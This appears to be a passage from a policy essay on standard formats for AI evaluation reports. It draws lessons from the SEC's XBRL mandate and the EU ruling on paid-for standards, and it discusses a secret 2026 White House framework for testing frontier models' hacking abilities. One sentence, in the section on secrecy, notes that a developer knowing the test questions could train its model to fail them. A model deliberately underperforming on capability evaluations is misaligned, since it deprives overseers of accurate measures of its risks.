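The early data was poor. *Does It Add Up?* (Debreceny, Farewell and colleagues, 2010) examined the first filings by about 400 large companies and found that roughly a quarter contained figures that didn't add up. The main cause was confusion over plus and minus signs. A tag for payments already means money going out, so a company that enters minus $5 million has in effect reported receiving $5 million. AI results are open to the same sign error in scores where lower is better. Trevor Harris and Suzanne Morsfield of Columbia Business School reported in 2012 that few investors were using the data, partly because they didn't trust it.

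The SEC had expected mistakes, so for about two years after a company's first tagged filing, it limited the company's liability for errors made in good faith and corrected promptly. It ended this leniency for everyone in October 2014. A consortium called XBRL US later set up a committee to write automatic checks that companies could run before filing, and FASB now publishes some of these checks with its tags.

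Companies may create their own tags, but only where no standard tag fits. These work like extension fields and cause the same problems. In 2014 SEC staff reported that the largest companies had been using fewer custom tags each year, but smaller companies had not. Some of the difference seemed to come from the outside firms that prepared the filings. A regulator that mandates an evaluation format should therefore publish custom-field rates for each converter as well as for each developer.

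Companies used to file two copies of their accounts with the SEC, one for people and one for computers, and the copies could disagree. In 2019 the SEC began phasing in a format that puts the machine-readable tags inside the document people read. A developer could do the same with its model report, so that a score in the text and the same score in the database are a single entry.

The SEC precedent is weaker for AI evaluations because evaluators don't agree on what counts as adequate elicitation. Accountants had spent decades agreeing on what revenue means before anyone tagged it, and the law already required companies to disclose it. If a regulator copied the SEC today, it could get figures that had the same tag but didn't measure the same thing.

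### Standards that people have to pay for

In 2018 two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, saying that disclosure would harm the commercial interests of the bodies that sell them. A lower court agreed. On 5 March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice overturned the decision. It held that harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects, that people must be able to read them to know their rights and duties, and that this public interest outweighed the sellers' commercial interest.

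Suppose CEN and CENELEC wrote a harmonised standard for AI evaluation reports and charged €150 for it. After the ruling, a journalist who wanted to check a developer's report against the standard could ask the Commission for a copy. A programmer who wanted to build a free validator would have less legal certainty, because the validator would have to reproduce the standard's field names and definitions, and the Court did not decide whether copyright protects the text. The Court also did not order anyone to put standards online. ISO and IEC, whose texts many European standards adopt, have since gone to court over the Commission's disclosures.

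The ruling might not help if a regulator recommended a paid-for format without going through the harmonised procedure. American law is somewhat more permissive about copying. In 2023 a federal appeals court held that Public.Resource.Org could post standards online, for non-commercial use, once the government had incorporated them into law. But neither ruling gives a schema's users the same rights as an open licence, and going to court for permission to write a converter is expensive.

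Standards bodies, however, pay for their work by selling standards, so one that must give away any standard with legal force will need money from elsewhere. A fee like FASB's would provide that money for evaluation formats. Until such funding exists, legislators should cite only formats that are already free to read and copy.

### The White House testing framework

People may also be unable to read the terms because the government keeps them secret. In June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to build a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. According to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, he also told them to design a voluntary framework through which developers could find out whether a model counted as a "covered frontier model". Participating developers give the government access to the model for up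 to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

The White House finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune on 4 August that the administration had no plans to publish the framework, and outsiders know about it mostly from leaks. Sources told Axios that it covers only closed models and doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", the two terms that decide which models are covered.

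Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the text of the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. In mid-September the government released 132 pages with almost everything blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). On 30 October officials withheld another 30 records, totalling 60 pages. Their index of these records, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), lists the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. The officials cited national security, a cybersecurity law, and the confidentiality of advice within government. There is no sign that they had published the framework by early December.

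Most of the other records are messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could use a covered model before its release. The earliest dates from 25 June, five weeks before the framework was finished. These messages complicate the official description of the scheme. The CADE Project's *White House finalises voluntary AI hacking tests for frontier models* notes that the June order gives the government no authority to delay or prevent a release. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) alleges that officials are choosing which companies can release products and which customers get them. The index supports the claim about early customers, but it doesn't show that anyone blocked a release.

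Some of the secrecy is justified, because a developer that knew the test questions could train its model to fail them. In The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026), Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, rightly says that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. The government has already shown that partial disclosure is possible by publishing results from its joint test with Britain of Kimi K3's hacking abilities.

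On 9 September, 28 organisations from across the political spectrum asked Trump to release the framework. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), argues that rules known only to the largest companies could lead to regulatory capture and disadvantage smaller and open-source laboratories. The framework reportedly exempts open models, which weakens the argument about open-source laboratories. The argument is stronger for a small company with a closed model, which can't tell in advance whether the government will consider the model covered or what it should prepare.

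People who reuse the results are worse off than any developer. If a company announces that the government tested its model and raised no concerns, a bank deciding whether to give the model access to its systems can't find out what score would have raised concerns, whether the safeguards were active, or how hard the testers tried. The bank would learn more from a mediocre model report. The administration could fix much of this by publishing the seven pages with the thresholds removed, along with a short record of each test that gives the model's exact version, the date, the safeguards and the hours of elicitation.

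### Mandating early or waiting

The argument for an early mandate is that developers and evaluators no longer have reason to wait. No developer has to disclose before its competitors, and evaluators know that the work of adapting their software won't be wasted. Only a small fraction of listed companies joined the voluntary XBRL programme that the SEC ran from 2005, but all of them were filing in XBRL within about two years of the SEC starting to require it. An early mandate also takes effect before companies have built their own incompatible systems, which they would later defend.

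One argument for delay is that a mandate locks in whatever format exists. No current format handles uplift studies well, so a law that named one now could steer companies towards tests that fit that format. Ziosi and colleagues describe the general dilemma that acting too early can entrench ineffective policies, while acting too late can leave society exposed to serious risks.

The other argument is that a compulsory format costs small companies a larger share of their revenue. Suppose it takes 400 hours a year at $100 an hour. That $40,000 is 0.008% of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million and 2% for a start-up that earns $2 million. The cost may fall over time, as it did with XBRL, but the first small companies to comply still paid the higher price. A survey by XBRL US and the accountants' body AICPA found that small companies paid an average of about $10,000 a year in 2014 and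 about $5,500 in 2017. Both organisations had reason to want the burden to look light, but competition among software vendors makes a fall plausible.

A revenue threshold like California's removes most of this objection, because the companies with the most dangerous models mostly have large compliance departments. It doesn't protect small third-party evaluators. If a law requires developers to file in a certain format, they'll expect the evaluators they hire to supply it, and an evaluator with five staff may lose work to a large consultancy. To help small evaluators, the regulator could pay for a free converter and let evaluators file late.

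The case for waiting is much stronger for naming a format than for requiring developers to disclose how they tested. A law could already require them to state the exact version they tested, the active safeguards, the elicitation effort, the number of attempts behind each score, the margin of error and who ran the test. It could also require a list of every dangerous-capability test they ran. Companies could file this information in any layout, whichever schema becomes standard. Vague answers would be the main danger, so the regulator should publish examples of adequate and inadequate ones, as STREAM does.

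Regulators could cite a dated version of a format once it meets a few public conditions. Its maintainers should have released version 1.0 and promised a notice period for breaking changes. At least two unrelated testing programs should produce records in the format, and people reusing results should already have relied on real records in it. The licence should be open, and no company whose systems are tested should control the host. Regulators could phase in the requirement as the SEC did, starting with the largest developers and allowing a limited period of leniency for honest mistakes.

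The regulator also needs a way to stop relying on the format's host if a tested company gains control of it. The regulator could refuse the next version and keep citing the last one it had approved while another body took over the text. The open licence would allow this, but the new host would need people who know the format well enough to maintain it, so the regulator should employ a few of them before any dispute begins.
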